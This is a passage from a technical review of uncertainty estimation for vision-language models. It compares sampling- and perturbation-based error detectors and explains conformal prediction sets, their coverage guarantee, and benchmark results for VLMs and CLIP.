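The results also depend heavily on the settings. On MM-Vet with LLaVA-1.5-7B, VL-Uncertainty classified 82.1% of answers correctly, compared with 72.5% for semantic entropy. Slightly different ranges of blur lowered VL-Uncertainty's accuracy to between 74.3% and 76.2%. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter rephrasing model with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered it to 73.4%, and using a 0.5-billion-parameter one lowered it to 50.9%. Zhang and colleagues compared the settings on the same benchmark they used for the headline result, and it has only 218 questions. The advantage over semantic entropy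 may therefore be smaller on new data.

### Changes that should alter the answer

A model that ignores the image can give the same answer however the user blurs or rephrases the input. *FESTA* (Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy, 2025) therefore also uses inputs changed so that the right answer should be different. If the original question is whether a car is to the left of a cat, an equivalent input might use a greyscale image and a reworded question, while a complementary input asks whether the car is to the right of the cat. *FESTA* avoids the word "not" because models often handle negation badly.

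If qₑ is the share of equivalent inputs on which the model keeps its original answer, and q꜀ the share of complementary inputs on which it changes it, the uncertainty score is

U = −ln qₑ − ln q꜀

Suppose a model keeps its answer on nine of ten equivalent inputs but changes it on only two of ten complementary ones. The score's two terms are 0.11 and 1.61, for a total of 1.71. If a model always answers "yes", the first term is zero and the second is infinite, so the score detects an error that semantic entropy would miss.

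FESTA pairs every version of the image with every version of the question. Three of each would give nine equivalent and nine complementary inputs, so the model would have to answer at least 19 times, including once for the original question.

In the tests on images, Bhattacharya and colleagues evaluated five VLMs, including Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL, on two sets of 143 and 100 questions about the positions of objects. They report a 33.3% relative improvement in AUROC, which would be a rise from 0.60 to 0.80, for example. The size of the gain is uncertain because the sets are small. With 100 questions, half of them answered wrongly, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05.

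FESTA suits questions with a clear opposite, such as left and right. It is harder to write a complementary version of "What breed is this dog?" without replacing the dog in the image. A model can also pass both tests and still be wrong. If it always confuses left and right, it keeps its answer on equivalent inputs and changes it on complementary ones, so its uncertainty score is zero.

### Clean and noisy images

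Vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE) tests whether the answers depend on the image. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed it in *UniVRSE* for medical VLMs, which often repeat a plausible diagnosis whatever the scan shows. In their extended version, the VLM answers the question several times at high temperature, with small changes to the image such as cropping, rotation or brightening. An entailment model groups the answers by meaning. The method then repeats these steps with noise hiding the image's fine detail. Contrasting the two answer distributions is meant to give less weight to answers that come from language patterns rather than the image. The score is the entropy of the contrasted distribution.

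For a written report, the method first splits the text into separate claims and writes a question to check each one, so it can identify a particular doubtful sentence. This multiplies the computation required by the number of claims.

Liao and colleagues report that the extended version outperformed competing methods in tests covering three medical VLMs with 4 to 7 billion parameters, four question-answering datasets and two collections of radiology reports. This version requires output-level access because it weights the groups by token probabilities, although answer counts could replace those weights. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) reports that semantic entropy and VASE require 20 or more generated answers per question, plus the entailment model.

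### How the methods compare on the same models

Seifi and colleagues compared several of these methods on their twelve VLMs, using the same entailment model throughout. The table shows AUROC by answer length, with multiple choice counted as short, and cost relative to producing one answer.

| Method | Samples | Cost | Short | Sentence | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 6× | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
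| Semantic entropy | 10 | 11× | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| VASE | 5 | 6× | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 10 | 11× | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| KLE | 10 | 11× | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

VL-Uncertainty was no better than drawing ten answers to the unchanged question. VASE matched ten-sample semantic entropy with a reported six passes. Whether VASE uses fewer passes depends on how one counts them, since five answers to the clean image and five to the noisy one would bring its total to eleven, the same as semantic entropy. Comparing the answers differently, as KLE does, helped more than changing the input.

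Perturbing the input could still be useful for GPT-6 Astra and other commercial models that no longer let users raise the temperature, because rephrasing a question or blurring an image can produce varied answers without changing it. Seifi and colleagues tested only open-weight models, where users can adjust the temperature, so their comparison doesn't cover this case.

KLE's lead may not hold for other models, because all twelve VLMs belong to the InternVL and Qwen-VL families. Wang and Zhang compared 24 black-box methods, including some based on sampling and some on stated confidence, across four text-only models and four dataset settings. No method was consistently the best, but those that combined several signals did well in most settings.

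### Combining disagreement with unclear inputs

FUSE combines disagreement with an estimate of how ambiguous the image and question are. A CLIP encoder first embeds each input as a single point. Another model, trained on image-text pairs, then turns each point into a probability distribution, which is wider when the input is more ambiguous. FUSE uses the width of these distributions as a first estimate of the uncertainty.

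The VLM then generates 50 answers. FUSE represents each by the model's hidden state at the last token, a vector that reflects what the answer means. The further apart these vectors lie, the higher the uncertainty. Answers with low token probabilities count for more. FUSE uses Bayes' rule to combine this evidence with the first estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

Zhang and Carlone treat the width of the embeddings as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic. The two can't be fully separated, because a blurred photograph can also make a model's answers vary.

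On LLaVA-1.5-13B, FUSE had an AUROC of 0.883 on VQAv2, 0.761 on OK-VQA and 0.796 on AdVQA. These scores are 0.04 to 0.05 higher than semantic entropy's, but only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than those of UMPIRE, an earlier method that also combines the diversity of sampled answers with the model's confidence in them. Without the weights from token probabilities, FUSE scored 0.864, 0.750 and 0.774, almost exactly matching UMPIRE's scores.

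FUSE uses hidden states, token probabilities and the encoder's embeddings, so it requires white-box access and works only with open-weight models. It also uses 500 labelled examples to set its parameters.

### When agreement and disagreement mislead

Drawing more samples does little to reveal consistent errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time, ten samples all agree in 90% of cases, and even 50 samples all agree in 61%. KLE, the best single method by answer rate at 20% risk, still falls far short of a perfect ranking on that measure. Seifi and colleagues attribute the gap to confidently wrong answers, which no method ranks as uncertain.

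The problem is worst for multiple-choice questions. At a temperature of 1, ten sampled answers per question fell into an average of 1.4 groups on ScienceQA and 2.3 on MMMU, compared with 5.6 on the open questions of MM-Vet. Many right and wrong answers therefore have the same entropy of zero. Suppose all ten samples agree for 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Even if every remaining wrong answer had a higher entropy than every remaining right one, the AUROC would be only 0.70.

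Disagreement can also occur without any error. "What is in this picture?" has many right answers, and a model that names the dog in one answer, the sofa in another and the window in a third has high entropy. Long answers cause a similar problem. Two correct descriptions of a street may mention different details, so neither implies the other and the software counts them as separate meanings.

Methods that change the input may also change the right answer. Flipping a photograph swaps left and right, and cropping can remove one of the people the model should count. In the MM-Vet tests by Zhang and colleagues, VL-Uncertainty classified 71.6% of answers correctly when it flipped the images, 67.4% when it cropped them and 64.7% when it erased parts of them. Plain semantic entropy did better than all three, at 72.5%. Blurring worked best on that benchmark, but even a slight blur can make a barely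 legible shop sign unreadable, and the model's answers will then vary even if it read the original correctly.

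## How does conformal prediction guarantee that a set contains the right answer?

Conformal prediction produces a set of candidate answers and limits how often that set will miss the right one. A model's stated confidence and the disagreement among ten sampled answers provide no such limit on the model's errors. If the chosen error rate α is 10%, the prediction set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. The average rate at which sets contain the right answer is called coverage.

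The basic method needs a calibration set and a list of candidate answers, such as the options of a multiple-choice question. The guarantee applies to the prediction set, not to the model's top answer.

### From calibration examples to a threshold

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it in four steps:

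1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is higher when candidate y is a worse fit for input x.
2. Compute the score of the right answer for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, keep every candidate whose score is at most q.

The simplest common score is one minus the model's probability for the candidate:

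s(x, y) = 1 − p(y)

It is called LAC, short for "least ambiguous set-valued classifiers". For CLIP, p(y) is the softmax probability of a class. For a generative VLM answering a multiple-choice question, it can be the token probability of the option's letter. Both require output-level access, whereas likelihoods that the model states in its reply require only the text.

Suppose a user has nine calibration questions and accepts an error rate of 20%. The LAC scores of the nine right answers, from lowest to highest, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85. The score of 0.85 means the model gave that right answer a probability of 0.15. k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60. For a new question, the method keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.40.

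With a threshold of 0.40, the sets can differ a lot from one question to the next. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.48, 0.42, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains the first two. If the probabilities are 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, the set is empty. If the model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.95, the set contains only that option.

The calibration examples must be new to the model. If it has memorised them from its training data, it will give their right answers unusually high probabilities. The threshold will then be too strict, and sets for new questions will miss the right answer too often.

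### Why the guarantee holds

The set for a new question contains the right answer exactly when that answer's score is at most q, the k-th smallest calibration score. To prove coverage, we need to find only the probability that the right answer's score is at most q.

In the example, the nine calibration scores divide the number line into ten intervals: one below 0.05, one between each pair of neighbouring scores, and one above 0.85. If the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores, so it is equally likely to fall in any interval. Eight of the ten intervals lie below 0.60, so the probability of coverage is 8/10, the 80% the user asked for.

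The general proof has the same form. Assume first that no two scores are equal. Among the n + 1 scores, the rank of the new one is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n + 1. It is below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is k or lower, so

P(the set contains the right answer) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

The inequality holds because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Rounding adds less than one, so without ties the coverage is also less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only increase coverage, so the lower bound always holds but the upper bound may not.

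The n + 1 in the formula accounts for the new case. With ten calibration examples and a target of 80%, the formula takes the ninth smallest score, which gives a coverage of 9/11, or 82%. Taking the eighth smallest, because eight is 80% of ten, would give a coverage of only 8/11, or 73%.

A small calibration set also limits which targets are possible. If α is below 1/(n + 1), k is larger than n, so there is no k-th score and the method has to keep every candidate. With nine examples, this happens for any target above 90%.

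The proof uses only the order of the scores and nothing about the model. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an extreme case in which the scores are random. The sets still contain the right answer at the target rate, but they are useless because each is a random selection of options, made large enough to reach that rate.

The stated probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. A user who draws one calibration set and keeps its threshold gets a coverage that may be higher or lower than the target. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this coverage when scores don't tie:

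Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With nine examples and a target of 80%, this is Beta(8, 2), so about one calibration set in five has a true coverage below 70%. With 1,000 examples and a target of 90%, coverage is usually between 88% and 92%, and they recommend roughly that number for most purposes.

### Adaptive prediction sets

With a threshold of 0.60, LAC returns only options with a probability of at least 0.40, so it can never return more than two. It returns none when the model is so undecided that every option falls below 0.40. Angelopoulos and Bates note that LAC gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often.

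Adaptive prediction sets (APS) use a score that takes the other options into account. To score a candidate, add up the probabilities of all options that are at least as likely as it is, including the candidate itself:

s(x, y) = Σ p(j), over all options j with p(j) ≥ p(y)

If the probabilities are 0.48, 0.42, 0.07 and 0.03, the APS scores are 0.48, 0.90, 0.97 and 1.00. Calibration works as before, but the threshold changes because the scores are different. The table assumes an APS threshold of 0.88.

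| Option probabilities | LAC set (threshold 0.60) | APS scores | APS set (threshold 0.88) | APS set with one more option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.42, 0.07, 0.03 | First two | 0.48, 0.90, 0.97, 1.00 | First | First two |
| 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | Empty | 0.35, 0.65, 0.85, 1.00 | First three | All four |
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | First | 0.95, 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 | Empty | First |

APS gives a large set when the model is undecided, as it should. But the plain rule gives an empty set for the question on which the model is most confident, because 0.95 is already above the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore include the option that brings the running total to or past the threshold, as in the last column. Every set then contains at least the top option. The extra options can only raise coverage, but they make the sets larger.

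The same kind of repair works for LAC. If the set is empty, a user can return the model's top option instead. This cannot lower coverage, but it may not raise it much, since the top option in the second row has a probability of only 0.35.

### Coverage and accuracy

A model with 50% accuracy has the right answer as its top option half the time. It can still have 90% coverage if its sets are large enough, because a set counts as correct if the right answer is anywhere in it. The two-option set in the worked example counts as correct even if the right answer is the less likely of the two.

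When a method with 90% coverage returns a single option, that option can be right less than 90% of the time. Suppose the method returns one option for 60 of 100 questions and all four options for the other 40. The full sets always contain the right answer, so all ten misses are among the 60 single answers, and only 50 of those 60 (83%) are right. With fewer single answers and the same ten misses, that percentage would be even lower.

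Set size is an obvious uncertainty score for predicting failures. A system can accept an answer when it is the only one in the set and send larger sets to a person. The coverage guarantee doesn't establish how well this works. A confident mistake, such as a wrong option with a probability of 0.95, produces a set with one answer, so the user gets no warning. Software that treats smaller sets as more certain would also rank empty sets as the safest, even though they occur when the model is most undecided.

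Users need labelled examples to measure how often a set with only one answer contains the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend a more general check, which groups test cases by set size and measures coverage in each group.

### What the average can hide

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is the average over all cases. Suppose four fifths of a system's questions are about streets in daylight and one fifth are about streets at night. If the sets contain the right answer for 98% of the daylight questions and 58% of the night ones, the average is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. The system meets a 90% target even though its sets miss the right answer for 42% of the night questions.

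Conditional coverage would require the sets to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time for every kind of input, including the night scenes. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that no method can guarantee this in the most general case. In their example, marginal coverage is 90% even though the sets always cover the right answer for a group that makes up 90% of people and never cover it for the other 10%.

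If the groups are known in advance, the user can partly solve this problem by calibrating each group separately and applying that group's threshold to its new cases. In the street example, night scenes would get a more lenient threshold and larger sets. This guarantees average coverage within each group, but each group needs its own calibration examples. A 90% target requires at least nine, and stable coverage requires many more. The average can still hide failures in a smaller group that nobody separated, such as wet roads at night.

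Separate thresholds also don't help if the new cases differ from the calibration examples in some other way, because exchangeability then fails and the proof no longer applies.

### Conformal benchmarks of VLMs

Researchers have used conformal prediction mainly to compare models, with average set size as the measure of uncertainty. An early benchmark from 2024 tested 20 VLMs on five multiple-choice datasets. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above". The main finding was that a more accurate model could also be more uncertain. Uncertainty also fell as the language model inside the VLM grew.

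Azad and colleagues describe the models in that line of work as outdated and extend it to 18 newer ones, though these are now well behind the leading models too. Sixteen of the 18 gave access to token probabilities. The researchers prompted each model to reply with only the letter of an option, and read the log-probabilities of the letters. They targeted 90% coverage, using half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing.

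The table gives the range over these 16 models. The last column is the average set size that random selection would need for 90% coverage if every question had the full number of options.

| Dataset | Questions | Options | Accuracy | LAC set size | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 2,020 | 5 | 53–90% | 1.0–2.5 | 4.5 |
| AI2D | 3,090 | 6 | 49–82% | 1.3–3.0 | 5.4 |
| MMMU | 794 | 5 | 32–58% | 2.5–4.1 | 4.5 |
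| WorldMedQAV (medical images) | 1,140 | 6 | 28–64% | 2.8–4.8 | 5.4 |
| MathVision | 1,530 | 6 | 17–38% | 3.8–5.1 | 5.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,210 | 10 | 11–34% | 6.8–9.2 | 9.0 |

On ScienceQA, the sets can be useful. Those from InternVL3 8B, an open-weight model, averaged 1.0 options and contained the right answer 92.2% of the time, though the conformal method added little because the model's top answer was already right 90.4% of the time. On MMMU-Pro, the same model had the smallest sets, but they still averaged 6.8 of the ten options. LLaVA-1.5 7B's sets were valid but gave the user almost no information, because they averaged 9.2 options, about as many as random selection would need to match their measured coverage of 91.4%.

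LAC had smaller sets than APS for most models, partly because APS covered the right answer more often than the 90% the user asked for. Azad and colleagues take the smaller sets as a sign of LAC's strength, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the two methods had different coverage. On ScienceQA, APS covered the right answer more than 95% of the time for 14 of the 16 models, and 99.9% of the time for InternVL3 2B. With roughly 1,000 calibration questions and no tied scores, average coverage should exceed 90% by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Ties could explain the excess, as could a rule that adds an extra option to each set.

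Azad and colleagues also recommend choosing the score to suit the task. For medical questions, they suggest a third score, based on the gap in probability between the two most likely options. But on WorldMedQAV, the medical dataset, this score produced larger sets than LAC for 15 of the 16 models.

### Coverage below the target

Of the 288 combinations of model, dataset and score, about 80 had a measured coverage below 90%. This is not alarming, because the guarantee is an average over calibration sets. With a single split, even a perfect implementation would fall slightly below 90% in many cases.

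Some of the shortfalls are too large for this explanation. The lowest coverage was 83.7%, for Molmo 7B with APS on MathVision. If half of the 1,530 questions were used for calibration and half for testing, Angelopoulos and Bates's formula for such fluctuations gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, which puts this result about four standard deviations below the target. Pixtral 12B was almost as far below on the same dataset, at 84.0% with the gap-based score.

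Task difficulty alone can't explain the shortfalls, although Azad and colleagues link the two and call the shortfalls "minor slips." A harder dataset has higher calibration scores, so the threshold rises and the sets grow until coverage reaches the target. A shortfall of this size suggests that the two halves differed, perhaps because someone split the questions without shuffling them, or that the software contained an error. Repeating the split many times with new random halves, as Angelopoulos and Bates recommend, would show which explanation is right.

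### Do larger models know better what they don't know?

Azad and colleagues conclude that "models that know more also know better what they don't know". Their evidence is that larger models in a family usually have smaller sets. InternVL3's LAC sets averaged 4.2 options at 1 billion parameters, 3.6 at 2 billion and 3.2 at 8 billion. Gemma 3's averaged 4.4 at 4 billion and 3.7 at 27 billion.

However, sets also shrink when a model gets more questions right. For example, a model might give its four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 on every question, with its top option right 50% of the time, its second 25% and its third 15%. To reach 90% coverage, the method must always keep three options. A better model might give the same fixed probabilities, but with its top option right 75% of the time and its second 15%, so two options are enough. Its sets are smaller only because it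 is more accurate. Neither model's confidence ever changes, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.5 for both models.

Something similar may explain most of the published results. Across the 16 models, the correlation between average accuracy and average LAC set size is about −0.96, so accuracy accounts for over 90% of the variation in set size. This leaves little for a separate ability to recognise errors to explain. A straight line fitted to the 16 points predicts sets of about 3.5 options for the two largest models listed, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Gemma 3 27B. Their actual sets were slightly larger, at 3.6 and 3.7. If larger models were especially good at recognising their own errors, one would expect their sets to be smaller than the line predicts.

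A larger, more accurate model doesn't always produce smaller sets. InternVL3 2B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B both had LAC sets averaging 3.6 options, although the second model is 36 times larger and was right 55.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the first. On the medical questions of WorldMedQAV, both had sets averaging 3.8 options and coverage of about 95%, although accuracy was 40.6% for the small model and 63.8% for the large one.

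Confident mistakes would explain this. When a model gives the right answer a tiny probability on many calibration questions, the threshold becomes lenient, so extra options enter the sets even for questions the model answers correctly. The large model was considerably more confident than the small one on WorldMedQAV, which fits this explanation. The entropy of its option probabilities averaged 0.54, compared with 1.07 for the small model.

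Entropy measures only how concentrated a model's probabilities are, and a model can be very sure of wrong answers. Azad and colleagues nonetheless treat low entropy as further evidence of good uncertainty estimates. Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, had an average entropy of 0.105 on MMMU-Pro, roughly that of a model that gives one option 98% and another 2%, but it answered only 34.0% of the questions correctly. By the paper's standard, its entropy was the best of the 16 models on that dataset, although it looks much more like a sign of severe overconfidence.

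The paper's discussion of the medical results is more cautious than its conclusion, and suggests that skill with medical images and awareness of uncertainty may develop separately. One could test whether larger models recognise their errors better by measuring the AUROC of the top option's probability for each model, or how often single-option sets are right. Average set size can't show this because it depends on both skill and awareness of uncertainty.

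### A formula and a table that cannot be right

The gap-based score, which the paper calls the margin score, is printed as

s(x, y) = p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎

where p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the probabilities of the two most likely options. The candidate y doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so every option of a question has the same score. The method must then keep all of the options or none. For probabilities of 0.48, 0.42, 0.07 and 0.03, each option scores 0.06. With a threshold of 0.50, all four would stay in the set. For a question on which the top option has 0.95 and the next 0.03, each option scores 0.92 and the set would be empty.

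This would still satisfy the coverage guarantee, which holds for any score, but it doesn't match the reported results. If every non-empty set contained all of a question's options, it would contain at least two, so the average size at 92.0% coverage would be at least 1.84. But the paper reports an average of 1.0 for InternVL3 8B on ScienceQA at that coverage. The software must have used another formula, perhaps one that compares each candidate's probability with that of the most likely option. Readers can't reproduce these results from the paper without knowing that formula.

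The results that Azad and colleagues obtained from stated likelihoods have a different problem, as each model's figures are the same on all six datasets. GPT-4o-mini's LAC sets always average 1.93 options, and Claude Haiku 4.5's always average 2.98. Each model's coverage is also constant, like the repeated accuracies in the same part of the paper. One model could hardly have the same average set size on school science questions with five options and professional questions with ten. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini's actual token probabilities, the average size of its LAC sets ranged from 1.8 options on ScienceQA to 8.0 on MMMU-Pro.

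Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's results vary between datasets, from an average set size of 2.77 options on AI2D to 9.13 on MMMU-Pro. All its published accuracies, set sizes and coverage rates are multiples of 1/60 after rounding, which suggests a test of only 60 questions per dataset. If the calibration sets were equally small, measured coverage would have a standard deviation of more than 5 percentage points, so a result of 85% would be compatible with the 90% target. The paper therefore gives little evidence about how well conformal sets work for commercial models that return only text.

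## Does the guarantee stay valid and useful for image classifiers such as CLIP?

CLIP's prediction sets contain the right class as often as conformal prediction guarantees, provided the calibration images and the new images are exchangeable. This holds even though OpenAI trained CLIP on very different images. But the sets are larger on unfamiliar tasks, and a set of 27 aircraft types does little to identify the one in a photograph. Tuning CLIP for the task makes the sets smaller, but the guarantee no longer holds if the tuning uses the calibration labels.

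### Valid but large sets

In *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025) measured the size of CLIP's prediction sets on 15 datasets: ImageNet, four variants of it, and ten narrower collections, including satellite images, flowers and textures. They calibrated on half of each dataset's test images and tested on the other half, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

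With ViT-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP that was right 63.8% of the time, LAC sets with a 90% coverage target averaged 5.5 classes and contained the correct class 89.9% of the time. Raising the target to 95% nearly doubled the average size, to 10.2 classes. APS sets were larger, averaging 9.9 classes at the 90% target and 16.9 at 95%.

Set size varies greatly between tasks. With a weaker version of CLIP, ResNet-50, LAC sets at the 90% target contained an average of 1.1 of the 37 pet breeds but 27.3 of the 100 aircraft types. CLIP's accuracy was 85.7% on the pets and 16.9% on the aircraft.

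### Why tuning on the calibration labels breaks the guarantee

Tuning on the calibration labels causes the same problem as memorising the calibration images. It raises the probability of the correct class more for those images than for new ones, so the threshold becomes too strict.

In the earlier example, the nine calibration scores were 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85, and the threshold for a target of 80% was the eighth score, 0.60. If tuning halves all nine scores but doesn't lower the scores of new images, the threshold falls to 0.30. Before tuning, 0.30 was the sixth score, so the right class of a new image has only about a 6 in 10 chance of scoring that low. Coverage is then about 60%, although the formula still gives 80%. If tuning also lowers the scores of new images, but by less than half, coverage is between 60% and 80%.

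Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues reproduced the problem by training a small classifier on CLIP's similarity scores and the calibration labels, then calibrating on the same images. The resulting sets missed their coverage target.

A user can avoid this by tuning on one set of labelled images and calibrating on another. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (*Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, 2024) tested four ways of tuning CLIP with 16 labelled images per class. Across 11 datasets, tuning shrank the average LAC set from 5.3 classes to about 2.1, and the average APS set from 7.0 to between 2.9 and 3.5. Coverage also became more even across classes. With LAC, the average gap between a class's coverage and the target fell from 11.4 percentage points to between 8.3 and 8.8.

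Two of the four methods train a small layer on top of CLIP's embeddings, which requires only output-level access. The other two learn better text prompts, which requires access to the text encoder's weights. All four need labelled images beyond the calibration set, and a task with 100 classes would take 1,600 of them. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues consider extra labels unrealistic for problems such as detecting rare diseases.

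### Adjusting calibration and test images together

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues propose Conf-OT, a method that adjusts CLIP's scores without a second labelled set. It works in five steps:

1. Arrange CLIP's similarity scores, divided by its temperature, in a table with one row per class and one column per image, including both calibration and test images. Replace each score s with exp(s).
2. Count how often each class occurs among the calibration labels. Rescale each row so that its share of the table's total matches the frequency of that class.
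3. Rescale the columns so that all images have the same total. This disturbs the row totals, so repeat steps 2 and 3. Three rounds are enough.
4. Make each column sum to 1, and use its entries as the image's new class probabilities.
5. Separate the calibration images from the test images, and apply split conformal prediction as usual.

Steps 2 and 3 are the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast way to solve an optimal transport problem. If sₖᵢ is the scaled similarity between class k and image i, and qₖᵢ the corresponding entry in the adjusted table, the algorithm maximises

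Σ qₖᵢ sₖᵢ − ε Σ qₖᵢ ln qₖᵢ

with the row and column totals held fixed. The first term favours matching images to similar classes. The second keeps the assignments from becoming all-or-nothing, and ε controls its weight.

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in the calibration set, but CLIP gives four images cat probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and so labels them all as cats. The cat probabilities add up to 3 and the dog probabilities to 1, when both should add up to 2. Multiplying the cat probabilities by 2/3 and the dog probabilities by 2, then rescaling each image's two probabilities to sum to 1, gives cat probabilities of 0.75, 0.57, 0.44 and 0.33, so the last two images are now labeled as dogs.

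Coverage still holds because these steps treat calibration and test images alike. Swapping a calibration image with a test image would swap their scores and leave every other score unchanged. A new image's score is therefore still equally likely to have any rank, as the proof of coverage requires.

This argument is exact only when the class frequencies don't depend on which images are in the calibration set. Conf-OT takes the frequencies from the calibration labels, so swapping a cat image for a dog image would change them slightly. In an extreme case, a class with no calibration images would have a frequency of zero, and the printed formula would give it a probability of zero for every test image. In the experiments, average coverage still stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of the target, even with only 10% of the images in the calibration set.

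The table shows the average set size over the 15 datasets before and after the adjustment. MetaCLIP is a CLIP-type model trained on different data.

| Model | Accuracy | LAC, 90% target | LAC, 95% target | APS, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 54.7% → 57.3% | 10.8 → 8.6 | 19.2 → 15.5 | 16.4 → 12.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 63.8% → 66.7% | 5.5 → 4.4 | 10.2 → 8.0 | 9.9 → 7.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.6% → 74.7% | 2.9 → 2.5 | 5.4 → 4.5 | 6.4 → 4.9 |
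| MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 | 79.4% → 81.1% | 1.8 → 1.6 | 3.0 → 2.5 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Better accuracy explains only part of the reduction. On the flower dataset, ResNet-50's accuracy rose by one percentage point while its LAC sets shrank from 7.5 classes to 5.2.

The class frequencies matter more. When Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues assumed that all classes were equally common, ViT-B/16's LAC sets shrank only from 5.5 classes to 5.3, compared with 4.4 when they used the calibration frequencies. For APS, equal frequencies gave about half of the full reduction. Most of the gain for LAC therefore comes from the class counts in the labels, although the paper describes the method as unsupervised. On Food101, where every class is about equally common and the counts add no information, ResNet-50's LAC sets did not shrink at all.

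Conf-OT adds little computing time. Producing the sets for a whole dataset took an average of 0.61 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.42 seconds for plain LAC, while extracting the image embeddings took nearly four minutes. But the user needs the test images at hand and has to repeat the adjustment for every new batch. Batches can be small, though. With eight images at a time, LAC sets averaged 4.4 classes and coverage was 89.8%.

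Using unlabelled test images can push coverage below its target. With ResNet-50 and LAC, TransCLIP, an earlier method that the researchers adapted for comparison, reached 86.1% coverage at the 90% target and 88.1% at the 95% target. The researchers suspect the cause is a term in TransCLIP that links neighbouring images without optimising the calibration and test sets jointly.

The same group later adapted the joint approach to medical images in *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025). In *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) found a way to tune on individual labels as well. Full conformal prediction assigns the new image each candidate label in turn and fits the model to that image and the labelled images together. When the candidate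 label is correct, the new image has been treated the same way as the others, so exchangeability holds. This requires a separate fit for every new image and candidate label, but the researchers reduce the computation with a fast solver that needs no iterative training.

### Why better calibration can enlarge the sets

Fillioux and colleagues also compared conformal methods on 17 vision models, eight of them VLMs. They trained a classifier on each model's frozen embeddings and tested LAC, APS and regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS). RAPS adds a penalty to the APS score of every class beyond a chosen rank, to discourage long lists.

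For CLIP on ImageNet, all three methods had 90.0% coverage, with average set sizes of 3.0 classes for LAC, 3.7 for RAPS and 9.5 for APS. The larger APS sets made coverage somewhat more even across the 1,000 classes. In the worst-covered class, APS sets contained the right answer 56% of the time, compared with 43% for LAC and 42% for RAPS.

More accurate models had smaller sets under all three methods. The paper also concludes that large pre-trained models suit conformal prediction better than a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet labels. That holds clearly for APS, where the conventional model's sets averaged 38.8 classes, but under LAC they averaged 2.4, as small as those of any model in the comparison.

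The large APS sets come from the many unlikely classes. Suppose a model gives its top class a probability of 0.95 and divides the other 0.05 equally among 999 classes. APS then has to add 400 of those classes to reach a running total of 0.97. If the top probability falls to 0.94, APS has to add 500.

Temperature scaling can cause this kind of change. A temperature above 1 makes an overconfident model less confident by moving probability from the leading classes to the less likely ones. For CLIP, a temperature of 1.1 lowered the ECE from 0.027 to 0.016 but enlarged the APS sets from 9.5 classes to 11.1. The APS sets for DINOv2-B, a vision-only model, grew from 7.5 classes to 10.5. Temperature scaling also changes the threshold, but not by enough to offset the extra probability in the less likely classes. LAC sets hardly changed, because LAC doesn't add up probabilities across classes. RAPS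 sets also changed little, and CLIP's shrank slightly.

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found that temperatures below 1 made APS and RAPS sets smaller. The guarantee holds at any temperature chosen without looking at the calibration labels, so a user who wants both calibrated probabilities and small APS sets can use one temperature for the probabilities and another for the sets.

### When new images differ from the calibration images

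Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues got 90% coverage on drawings because they also calibrated on drawings. Without such calibration images, the guarantee no longer applies.

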